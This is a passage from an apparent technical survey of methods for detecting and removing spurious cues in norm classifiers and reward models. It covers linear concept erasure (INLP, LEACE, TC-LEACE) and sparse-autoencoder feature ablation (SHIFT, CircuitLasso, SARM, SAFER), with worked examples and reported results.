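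INLP removes only information that linear probes can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to word embeddings to remove gender. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a probe with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The remaining nonlinear information matters less if the erasure comes just before a linear output layer, because that layer can't extract it. If the erasure comes earlier, later layers may be able to recover the property.

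Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. Any damage to the activations might reduce accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives four of the six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
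|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

BERT encodes where phrases start, but removing this information did not reduce its accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, how accurately a probe could predict a property was almost uncorrelated (0.085) with how much removing that property reduced BERT's accuracy.

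The random comparison is essential for grammatical relations because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other useful information too.

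The results also depend on whether the input hides the word to be predicted. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. When the word was visible, removing the same information about phrases slightly improved accuracy.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. A linear probe's average output for a group of texts depends only on the group's average activation. If polite and blunt texts have the same average activation, the probe's average output is therefore the same for both groups, and for the usual convex losses, giving that output every time does at least as well as the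 probe.

Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least. For a two-valued property z, let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations and c the list of covariances between each activation and z. Then

a′ = a − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information. The effect of LEACE was concentrated in layer 11, while that of INLP was largest at layer 6. Part of the effect in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from removing other information along with part of speech.

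The researchers also tested a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Gender is a well-known spurious cue in this task, although the classifier does not judge norms. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the researchers retrained the output layer on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. An auditor should therefore repeat any test for reliance on a cue after retraining.

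### When the cue and the label overlap

Erasure assumes that the probe has found the direction for the cue and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when the cue has its own features and those features alone predict it perfectly. A probe trained to separate examples with the cue from those without it by the widest possible margin will also use features of the main task if they help to separate the hardest examples.

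In the original invented data, for example, every act is either polite and harmless, at (0, 1), or blunt and harmful, at (1, 0). A probe that uses only politeness, with w = (0, 1), separates the two kinds of act with a margin of 0.5. A probe that also uses harm, with w = (−1, 1), has a margin of 0.71, so training moves toward those weights. Projecting out that direction sends both kinds of act to (0.5, 0.5). The classifier 0.5 − h then gives every training item a score of zero, and its accuracy falls from 100% to chance.

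A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this fall that the classifier used politeness. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions doesn't solve the problem. In a network with hundreds of dimensions, removing a random direction rarely hurts performance much, whereas the probe's direction contains information about the label.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the cue, which they did by keeping it constant in the training data. One was an inference classifier, with negation as the cue. The other real-world classifiers worked on tweets. They judged either sentiment, with the writer's race as the cue, or whether the tweet mentioned another user, with gender as the cue. INLP eventually reduced the inference classifier to random guessing whenever negation was correlated with the label. Accuracy on both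 tweet tasks fell below 60%.

Stopping the erasure early can make a classifier more sensitive to the cue. On an artificial dataset where the cue matched the label 80% of the time, the researchers stopped when accuracy first dropped. Changing the cue in the text then changed the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure. Training a classifier to make a probe fail also left the cue in place, and could make a classifier that hadn't used it start doing so.

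They recommend giving any erasure method a classifier known to be clean and checking that it stays clean. For other classifiers they propose a score based on the examples that break the correlation:

spuriousness = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on the exceptions) / (clean classifier's accuracy on them)|.

If a classifier gets 60% of the exceptions right and a clean classifier gets 80% right, the score is 0.25. On the artificial dataset, this score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of editing the cue. It can't be computed when there are no exceptions, as in the original invented data.

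### Repairs

One fix is to remove fewer directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with less effect on other information in the word embeddings. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the directions for the cue and the label together and keeps them at right angles, so the cue directions are less likely to capture label information.

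LEACE also removes very little, but it fails the test with a clean classifier. Suppose 90% of acts in the invented data follow the usual pattern and the two exceptions make up 5% each. LEACE maps (h, p) to (h + 0.8(p − 0.5), 0.5). The averages for polite and blunt acts are now equal, but the first activation depends partly on politeness.

| Act | Share of data | 0.5 − h before LEACE | After LEACE |
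|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, polite | 45% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Harmful, blunt | 45% | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Harmless, blunt | 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, polite | 5% | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The verdicts are the same, but a polite description now scores 0.8 lower than a blunt description of the same act, whereas politeness had no effect on the score before the erasure. The ordinary cases have also moved close to the threshold, where a little noise could reverse the verdict. This may partly explain why LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on inference data by about 15 points in the *UNMASK* experiments.

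*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposed SPLICE, which equalises the averages but preserves the covariance between the activations and the label. Holstege et al. tested it on a toxicity classifier in which the language of a comment was the spurious cue. As the correlation between language and toxicity grew, SPLICE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE. They also proved that both methods lead to identical predictions if the developer retrains the output layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), so SPLICE can improve on LEACE only when the output layer stays fixed or the retraining uses regularisation.

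He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that part of the problem is unavoidable. Suppose that a linear score ignores politeness among acts with the same label, so that it averages s₁ for acceptable acts and s₀ for unacceptable ones whatever the wording. Let β be the share of polite acts that are acceptable minus the share of blunt acts that are. Then

average for polite acts − average for blunt acts = β(s₁ − s₀).

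LEACE equalises the averages, which makes the left side zero. If β isn't zero, s₁ must then equal s₀, and the score can't distinguish acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. So if the score still distinguishes them after LEACE, it must depend on politeness among acts with the same label.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences that remain among items with the same label. Ravfogel and colleagues had similarly suggested training each INLP probe within one class of the main task. In the invented example with exceptions, TC-LEACE replaces p with its average for acts that are equally harmful, which is 0.9 for harmless acts and 0.1 for harmful ones. The score 0.5 − h doesn't change. The flawed score 0.5 − h + 2p becomes 2.3 for every harmless act and −0.3 for every harmful one, which is correct in all four cases.

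A privacy study by He and colleagues used a known spurious cue in its main test. They took activations from a network trained on chest X-rays and fitted probes to detect a collapsed lung. The cue was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The table gives AUCs.

| What the probe predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
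|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among X-rays with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the linear probe's loss. After LEACE, treated patients became harder to detect than untreated ones, just as the polite harmless acts moved towards the threshold. Neither method hid the tube from nonlinear probes, which account for most of the last row. Yet a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 after LEACE on the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE guarantees that score, so the score is not evidence that the erasure works on other data or within each diagnosis.

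TC-LEACE needs examples that break the correlation, and each fit on these X-rays had only about 100 examples with a tube but no collapsed lung. On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, it helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated, and the average improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the original invented data, politeness never varies within a label, so TC-LEACE would remove nothing.

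### A small model of moral dilemmas

Goel, Das and Chopra applied several of these methods to a small norm classifier in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, presented at an AAAI workshop in January 2026. They trained it on the Moral Machine dataset, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The classifier is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but it has only two layers and 104,000 parameters. Its input gives the number of each of 23 character types, such as "Doctor" or "Criminal", in each of two groups. It agreed with people's choices 77.1% of the time on held-out scenarios. The paper doesn't compare this accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as sparing the larger group.

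Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 scenarios and estimated how much each character's presence changed the probability of sparing its group, with group size held constant. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 12 points and a baby in a pushchair by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. Because the researchers set the inputs themselves, this is fairly direct evidence that the model relied on these cues. Whether the cues are spurious depends on the norm, but few people would want a norm classifier to count homelessness against someone.

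They also found that the model's answer could depend on which group came first in the input. This cue is clearly spurious, though they treat it as a technical detail. They averaged the predictions for both orders, which makes the final answer consistent, but they don't report how large the order effect was.

The evidence about where the biases arise is weaker. Goel and colleagues scored each attention head by how much its attention varied and how strongly it correlated with biased decisions. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals appeared mainly in the second. They suggest correcting the bias against criminals at a particular head but did not ablate that head to check whether it causes the bias.

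Their third method, circuit probing, searches for a small set of neurons that encode a chosen quantity and then ablates them. They estimated a moral weight for each character from the model's own choices and used these weights to work out which group should score higher. In one part of the second layer, 45 of the 256 neurons encoded the answer with 95.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for always guessing the more common answer. Ablating all 45 lowered the model's agreement with these answers only from 92.1% to 90.8%, about 8% of its margin over that guess. Ablating the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

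So the model relies on these neurons a little, but far less than we would expect from the probe's accuracy. Other parts of the network may compensate for the missing neurons, as Fomin suggested for the malicious-request classifier. If so, the ablation underestimates how much the model uses the moral weights, but it still measures the effect of removing those neurons.

The gap between encoding and reliance could easily be larger in a full-sized classifier, which has more room for redundant and irrelevant information. The rest of the study is harder to extend to classifiers that read ordinary text. Its input reduces each dilemma to a list of characters, so the model can't respond to courteous wording, spelling or length, and the researchers don't have to discover which words express a cue. They could also vary all 23 character types directly, which is impossible for the open-ended properties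 of ordinary text.

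## Finding and ablating sparse features inside the classifier

If every acceptable text in the training data is polite and every unacceptable one is blunt, TC-LEACE removes nothing and LEACE removes the label along with the cue. But developers usually build a norm classifier on a language model trained on much other text, in which people are often polite about harmful things. The model may therefore represent politeness and harm separately, even though the classifier's training data never separate them. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating such representations into features. An auditor can inspect what each feature responds to and ablate those irrelevant to the norm.

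### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual units of a network are a poor place to look for a cue because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose the invented classifier stores harm and politeness in two mixed units, u₁ = p + h and u₂ = p − h. Its score, 0.5 − h + 2p, is then 0.5 + 0.5u₁ + 1.5u₂. Setting u₁ to zero leaves 0.5 + 1.5(p − h), which still rises with politeness, and setting u₂ to zero instead leaves 0.5 + 0.5(p + h), which scores harmful acts above equally polite harmless ones.

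A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the language model. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of latents,

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction vᵢ for each latent:

x̂ = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b_D.

Training adjusts the weights W_E, the directions vᵢ and the constants b_E and b_D to minimise

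‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises latent activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few latents. A newer design, TopK, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Neither design needs labelled examples.

In the mixed example, a good autoencoder would find one latent for politeness, with direction (1, 1), and one for harm, with direction (1, −1). Setting the politeness latent to zero removes p from both units, and the score becomes 0.5 − h.

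The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, and the remainder, ε = x − x̂, contains whatever the latents don't capture. Researchers who ablate a latent usually leave ε in place to avoid damaging the model.

### Ranking the latents and judging them

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders at 19 points in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents, for a total of more than 600,000. That is too many for anyone to read, so they first ranked the latents by estimated effect on the classifier.

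Let m be the classifier's loss on an example, −log P(correct label). The effect of latent i is the change in loss when it is set to zero:

effectᵢ = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x).

Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the slope:

effectᵢ ≈ −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ.

Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input, applied to latents instead of words. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimates effects in the early layers, so they average the slope over ten points between the latent's actual value and zero, as in integrated gradients. They sum the effects over the tokens in each text, average over texts, and keep the latents above a threshold.

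Like those saliency scores, the ranking misses cues that are absent from the examples, so an auditor who ranks latents using only blunt texts will not find the politeness latent.

A person then judges each latent on the list by looking at the passages of general text that activate it most strongly and the words whose predicted probability changes most when it is ablated. In a classifier of professions, Marks and colleagues ablated a latent that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another latent that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

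Latents are much easier to read this way than ordinary units. Raters scored the interpretability of the 30 most influential latents in that classifier at 81.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents and 36.0 for the most influential units. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the latents harder to read.

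### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues' procedure, SHIFT, is to rank the latents, judge their relevance to the task, ablate the irrelevant ones and, if necessary, retrain the classifier. They tested it on short professional biographies rather than norms, but with the worst kind of training data, in which the cue (gender) predicts the label (profession) perfectly because all the professors were men and all the nurses were women.

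The classifier was a logistic regression on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the words of each biography. The ranking produced 67 latents. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. Many of the 55 detected gendered pronouns or names. In a second version, the researchers also refitted the logistic regression on the same biased biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the output would be right if the task were to tell men from women, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

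| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Twenty job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 units ablated, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

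(The keyword method compares each biography with words such as "clinic" and "tenure" and trains a classifier on the similarities alone.)

The first two columns also give each classifier's accuracy on the exceptions, the female professors and male nurses. For everyone else, the output matches either both profession and gender or neither, so those cases cancel when gender is subtracted from profession. Accuracy on the exceptions is therefore profession − gender + 50. It rises from 24.5% for the original classifier to 84.5% with SHIFT and 91.1% after retraining.

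Ablating units worked much worse than ablating sparse features. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used units, because almost none were readable. The version in the table had an unfair advantage, since the researchers chose its units using gender labels on balanced data, but it still classified only 52.3% of the exceptions correctly.

The comparison with 55 latents chosen using the same kind of labels is meant to test human judgement. SHIFT matches that selection on profession and beats it on the worst group. But both selections took 55 latents from the same list of 67, so they must share at least 43. This overlap makes the close match weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

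SHIFT may work even when nobody knows the cue in advance, as the researchers say, but they built the dataset for this test and knew that the cue was gender. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of passages. A latent for a condescending tone, or for phrasing typical of one data source, could be far harder to judge.

### Zero, the average and retraining

The effect of ablating a latent depends on the value that replaces it. In the invented example, setting politeness to zero gives 0.5 − h, which classifies all four kinds of act correctly. Setting it to its average in the training data, 0.5, gives 1.5 − h. Harmless acts then score 1.5 and harmful ones 0.5, so every act passes. The scores are still in the right order, so refitting the threshold to any value between 0.5 and 1.5 corrects the verdicts.

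Setting a latent to zero isn't always the better choice. Suppose the network has a latent for bluntness, b = 1 − p. The same score is then 2.5 − h − 2b. Setting b to zero treats every text as polite, so the score becomes 2.5 − h and the classifier accepts everything. An auditor can't tell in advance whether the network stores a cue or its opposite, so it is safer to refit the threshold after any ablation.

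Refitting on the original biased data works in these examples because only h is left to learn from. But if the ablation leaves a trace of politeness, that trace still predicts every training label, and the classifier can learn to use it during retraining.

### Larger language models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders:

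score = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original).

Each A is accuracy on the intended task, measured on balanced data, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 1 means ablation closed the whole gap to A_balanced. The results in the table above give scores of about 0.86 for SHIFT and 1.00 after retraining.

They also replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they adjusted its instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is modest agreement for a cue as obvious as gender. Claude tended to miss connections that people saw.

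Ablating features from standard autoencoders throughout the first layers of Pythia-70M raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. Using a better autoencoder, TopK, at just one layer raised it to 90%.

The original test hardly made sense on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. The classifier of professors and nurses matched profession 86% of the time and gender only 64%, although both fitted the training data equally well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test, ablating profession so that the classifier would rely on gender. Training settings also affected the results, with gender accuracy on Gemma falling below 55% when batches were large.

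*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on the same language model and got the opposite preference, 69.6% for profession and 79.5% for gender. So an audit of one classifier is weak evidence about another, even if the language model and the task are the same.

The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, differs from SHIFT only in how the auditor finds the latents to read. It fits a regression that predicts the label from the latents at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and ranks the latents by the size of their weights. This needs no gradients.

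| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gemma-2-9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Keyword method | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
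| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Without retraining, both methods did far worse on these models than the keyword method, which uses no autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT removed the link with gender (gender accuracy was 51.6%), but the classifier still assigned the wrong profession to more than half of the biographies in the worst group. The threshold had probably shifted, because refitting only the output layer raised accuracy in the worst group to 92.4%. These models therefore need the retraining step, which was optional in the original experiment.

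With retraining, the advantage over keywords was 5.6 to 6.1 points for the worst group on the smaller model and disappeared on the larger one. To use keywords, someone has to write down what should count, which is easy for professors and nurses but much harder for a moral norm.

CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to read the resulting list of 59 or 71 latents, so saving 13 minutes would make little difference when auditing one classifier, though it would matter more when auditing many.

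### Redundancy

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained much lower scores on Karvonen and colleagues' scale. They tested classifiers for four pairs of professions, ablating 20 gender-linked latents in Pythia-70M. Their best score was 0.066, which means ablation closed less than 7% of the gap.

They compared three autoencoders of equal size. The first was a single large autoencoder. The second, which they call naive bagging, pooled eight smaller ones that differed only in their random starting weights. The third, called boosting, also used eight smaller ones, but each learned to reconstruct what the previous ones had missed.

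| Autoencoder | Professor or nurse | Architect or journalist | Surgeon or psychologist | Attorney or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, large | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Naive bagging | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Boosting | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

Gadgil and colleagues suggest that naive bagging did worst because it contains many near-copies of each gender latent, so ablating 20 of them leaves others that carry the same information. Boosting produces fewer copies because a later autoencoder benefits little from relearning what an earlier one has captured.

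Redundant latents can mislead an auditor. Suppose that in the invented classifier two latents, p₁ and p₂, both equal p, and the score is 0.5 − h + p₁ + p₂, which is the same function as before. Setting p₁ to zero lowers the score of a polite harmful act from 1.5 to 0.5, so the act still passes, and the other three verdicts also stay the same. An auditor who ablated one latent at a time and counted changed verdicts would conclude that the classifier ignores politeness, even though politeness has twice the weight of harm.

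Fomin suggested that this kind of overlap was why ablating 14 shortcut latents changed so little. Auditors should therefore ablate all the latents for a suspected cue together and report the changes in both score and verdicts. Ranking latents by regression may also leave duplicates off the list that a person reads, because a penalty like CircuitLasso's tends to keep one of several near-identical predictors and drop the rest.

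### What the autoencoder leaves out

A cue can also survive in the part of the activations that the latents don't reconstruct. Marks and colleagues found that this part made up roughly 1% to 15% of the variance, depending on the location in the model. A few per cent of the variance can fully encode a yes-or-no property.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested the effect of missing latents by repeating the professor-and-nurse experiment with only the first eighth of each autoencoder's latents.

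| Autoencoder | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Full, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Cut to an eighth | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Cut to an eighth, then retraining | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Cut and specialised | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| Cut and specialised, then retraining | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |

With the cut autoencoder, the classifier still relied on gender after ablation, and retraining didn't help. The ablation failed because the autoencoder no longer contained the necessary latents. Poor human judgement can't explain the failure, since Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels on balanced data to choose which latents to ablate.

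Autoencoders miss some concepts even when no latents have been removed, because they learn what is common in general text. A concept that appears once in a billion words may need an autoencoder with about a billion latents. Some cues that matter in a norm classifier could be this rare, such as a phrase from one annotation team's instructions.

The last two rows of the table show that a little more training recovered nearly all of the loss. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the language model's training data, then trained the cut autoencoder further on that text. An auditor who knows what kind of text the classifier will judge can do the same without knowing the cue.

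They also specialised the full autoencoder and report that worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining. That comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the figures for the ordinary autoencoder are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, whereas the specialised one used labels. After retraining, the difference was only half a point.

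### Reward models built from latents

One way to stop a cue from hiding in the reconstruction error is to let the output depend on latents alone. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model like this, called SARM. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, attached a TopK encoder and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the latents:

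r = Σ wᵢfᵢ.

Ablating latent i changes the reward by exactly −wᵢfᵢ, so its effect can be calculated without estimation. Interpretability doesn't usually improve a reward model's performance, but it didn't reduce this model's overall performance either. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.5 for the best conventional model in the comparison. It scored 91.3 on the safety section, behind five of the conventional models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the latents contribute something beyond extra capacity.

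They then tried to change one preference. They picked the latent with the strongest statistical link to safety, multiplied its weight by a constant and plotted the rewards before and after. The preferred responses to safety prompts scored higher, and the rewards of all other responses barely changed.

The second half of that result is weaker than it looks, because the "other" responses mix the rejected answers to safety prompts with answers about mathematics, facts and everything else. If the rejected answers' scores had also risen, the plot might not show it, and raising the scores of good and bad answers equally doesn't make a reward model safer. The share of safety prompts on which the better answer scores higher would have settled this, but the paper gives only the plots.

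Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used latents to clean a reward model's training data instead of editing the model. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses, most of them concerned with safety, and then trained an autoencoder on each model's activations. Let hᵢ⁺ be the total activity of latent i on the preferred responses and hᵢ⁻ its total on the rejected ones. They ranked the latents by the size of

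sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where the constant C keeps rarely active latents from reaching the top. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the highest-ranked latents to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got full marks. They used these to score every training pair, removed the pairs in which the preferred response looked least safe compared with the rejected one, and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows safety scores on RewardBench after they had removed 4% of the pairs.

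| Pairs removed | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| Chosen by the reward model's own scores | 92.84 | 94.46 |
| Chosen by latents | 94.20 | 96.46 |

The gains over no removal are 1.9 and 1.6 points, and 4% was the best of the five settings Shi and colleagues tried. With 8% removed, the paper gives the larger model's score as 95.95 in one place and 94.83 in another. The second figure would mean no gain, and the two figures differ by nearly as much as the effect. When Shi and colleagues did not adapt the autoencoder to safety data, removing 4% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's score to 90.27.

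A companion experiment gives clearer evidence that the latents track safety. Corrupting the labels of a small number of pairs chosen by the same scores damaged the models' safety much more than corrupting random pairs did, and barely affected their general chat ability.

SAFER uses GPT-4o's ratings to filter out latents that separate preferred from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. An auditor would want to keep these latents because they are candidates for spurious cues. The auditor could run the same ranking, examine the discarded latents, and test whether the reward model relies on them. The ranking alone wouldn't show this, because sᵢ measures how a latent correlates with the labels, not how it affects the reward.

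### Comparisons with ordinary probes

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so they should do something that simpler tools can't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on latents with ordinary probes trained on raw activations, under conditions where readable latents might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted data. The latent classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The autoencoders also looked promising at first for spotting spurious correlations in a dataset, but simple methods without an autoencoder turned out to do much the same.

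Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment in 2025 with a norm classifier meant to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly. Probes limited to a small number of autoencoder latents fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts. A probe trained on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations also lost accuracy, which suggests that the autoencoder had dropped information. The team gave this line of research lower priority.

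Fomin's malicious-request classifiers for Llama fit the pattern, since the one built on latents did worse on held-out sources than the one built on raw activations.

These results are serious evidence against using latents as a classifier's inputs. They apply less directly to SHIFT, which keeps the classifier's ordinary activations and uses latents only to choose what to remove. A set of latents can be too incomplete to support a good classifier and still include the one for gendered pronouns. But the same gaps also limit SHIFT, because an auditor can't ablate a latent that the autoencoder never learned. The successful tests of SHIFT used biographies and product reviews, with cues the researchers already knew. On the malicious-request classifiers, where nobody had planted the cues, ablating shortcut latents barely helped.

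### What a readable label tells an auditor

SHIFT relies on people or language models to judge what a latent is for from the examples that activate it most strongly. Those examples may not show everything that activates the latent, and they don't show how the rest of the network uses it.

GPT-4o labelled one of SARM's latents "ethical considerations", and the latent has a positive weight, so it raises the reward. Zhang and colleagues print three of the passages that activate it. One proposes a conversation about equality and respect, another warns against asking for sensitive information by email, and the third is a stock closing line that invites the user to "feel free to ask" if they have other questions. If the latent responds to such closing lines in general, the reward model is rewarding courtesy through a latent labelled as ethics, and an auditor who read only the label would keep the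 latent.

Three passages are too few to show whether that happens often. The more general problem is that judges see a small and unusual sample. Karvonen and colleagues showed their language model the five passages with the highest activation out of 10,000, but a latent may respond to something else at lower activations, which are more common. Marks and colleagues also noticed that their raters tended to label latents by topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A norm classifier's spurious cues could easily be grammatical.

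Researchers mostly check a latent's label by testing which inputs activate the latent. Yin and colleagues changed particular words in a prompt and confirmed that the latent's activation changed too. Muhamed and colleagues gave a language model the label and ten new texts, and asked which of them would activate the latent. A label can pass both tests even if the latent has no effect on the output, or has an effect that would be hard to guess from the label.

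Editing the text and ablating the latent together gives a stronger test. In the invented classifier, adding courtesy to a harmful act raises the score from −0.5 to 1.5. If the auditor has found every latent for politeness, the same edit should leave the score at −0.5 after the ablation. If the score still rises, either the latent's label was wrong or politeness also affects the output by another route. The auditor should also run edits that change whether the act is harmful, since an ablation that removed the classifier's sensitivity to harm as well would pass the first test but ruin the classifier.
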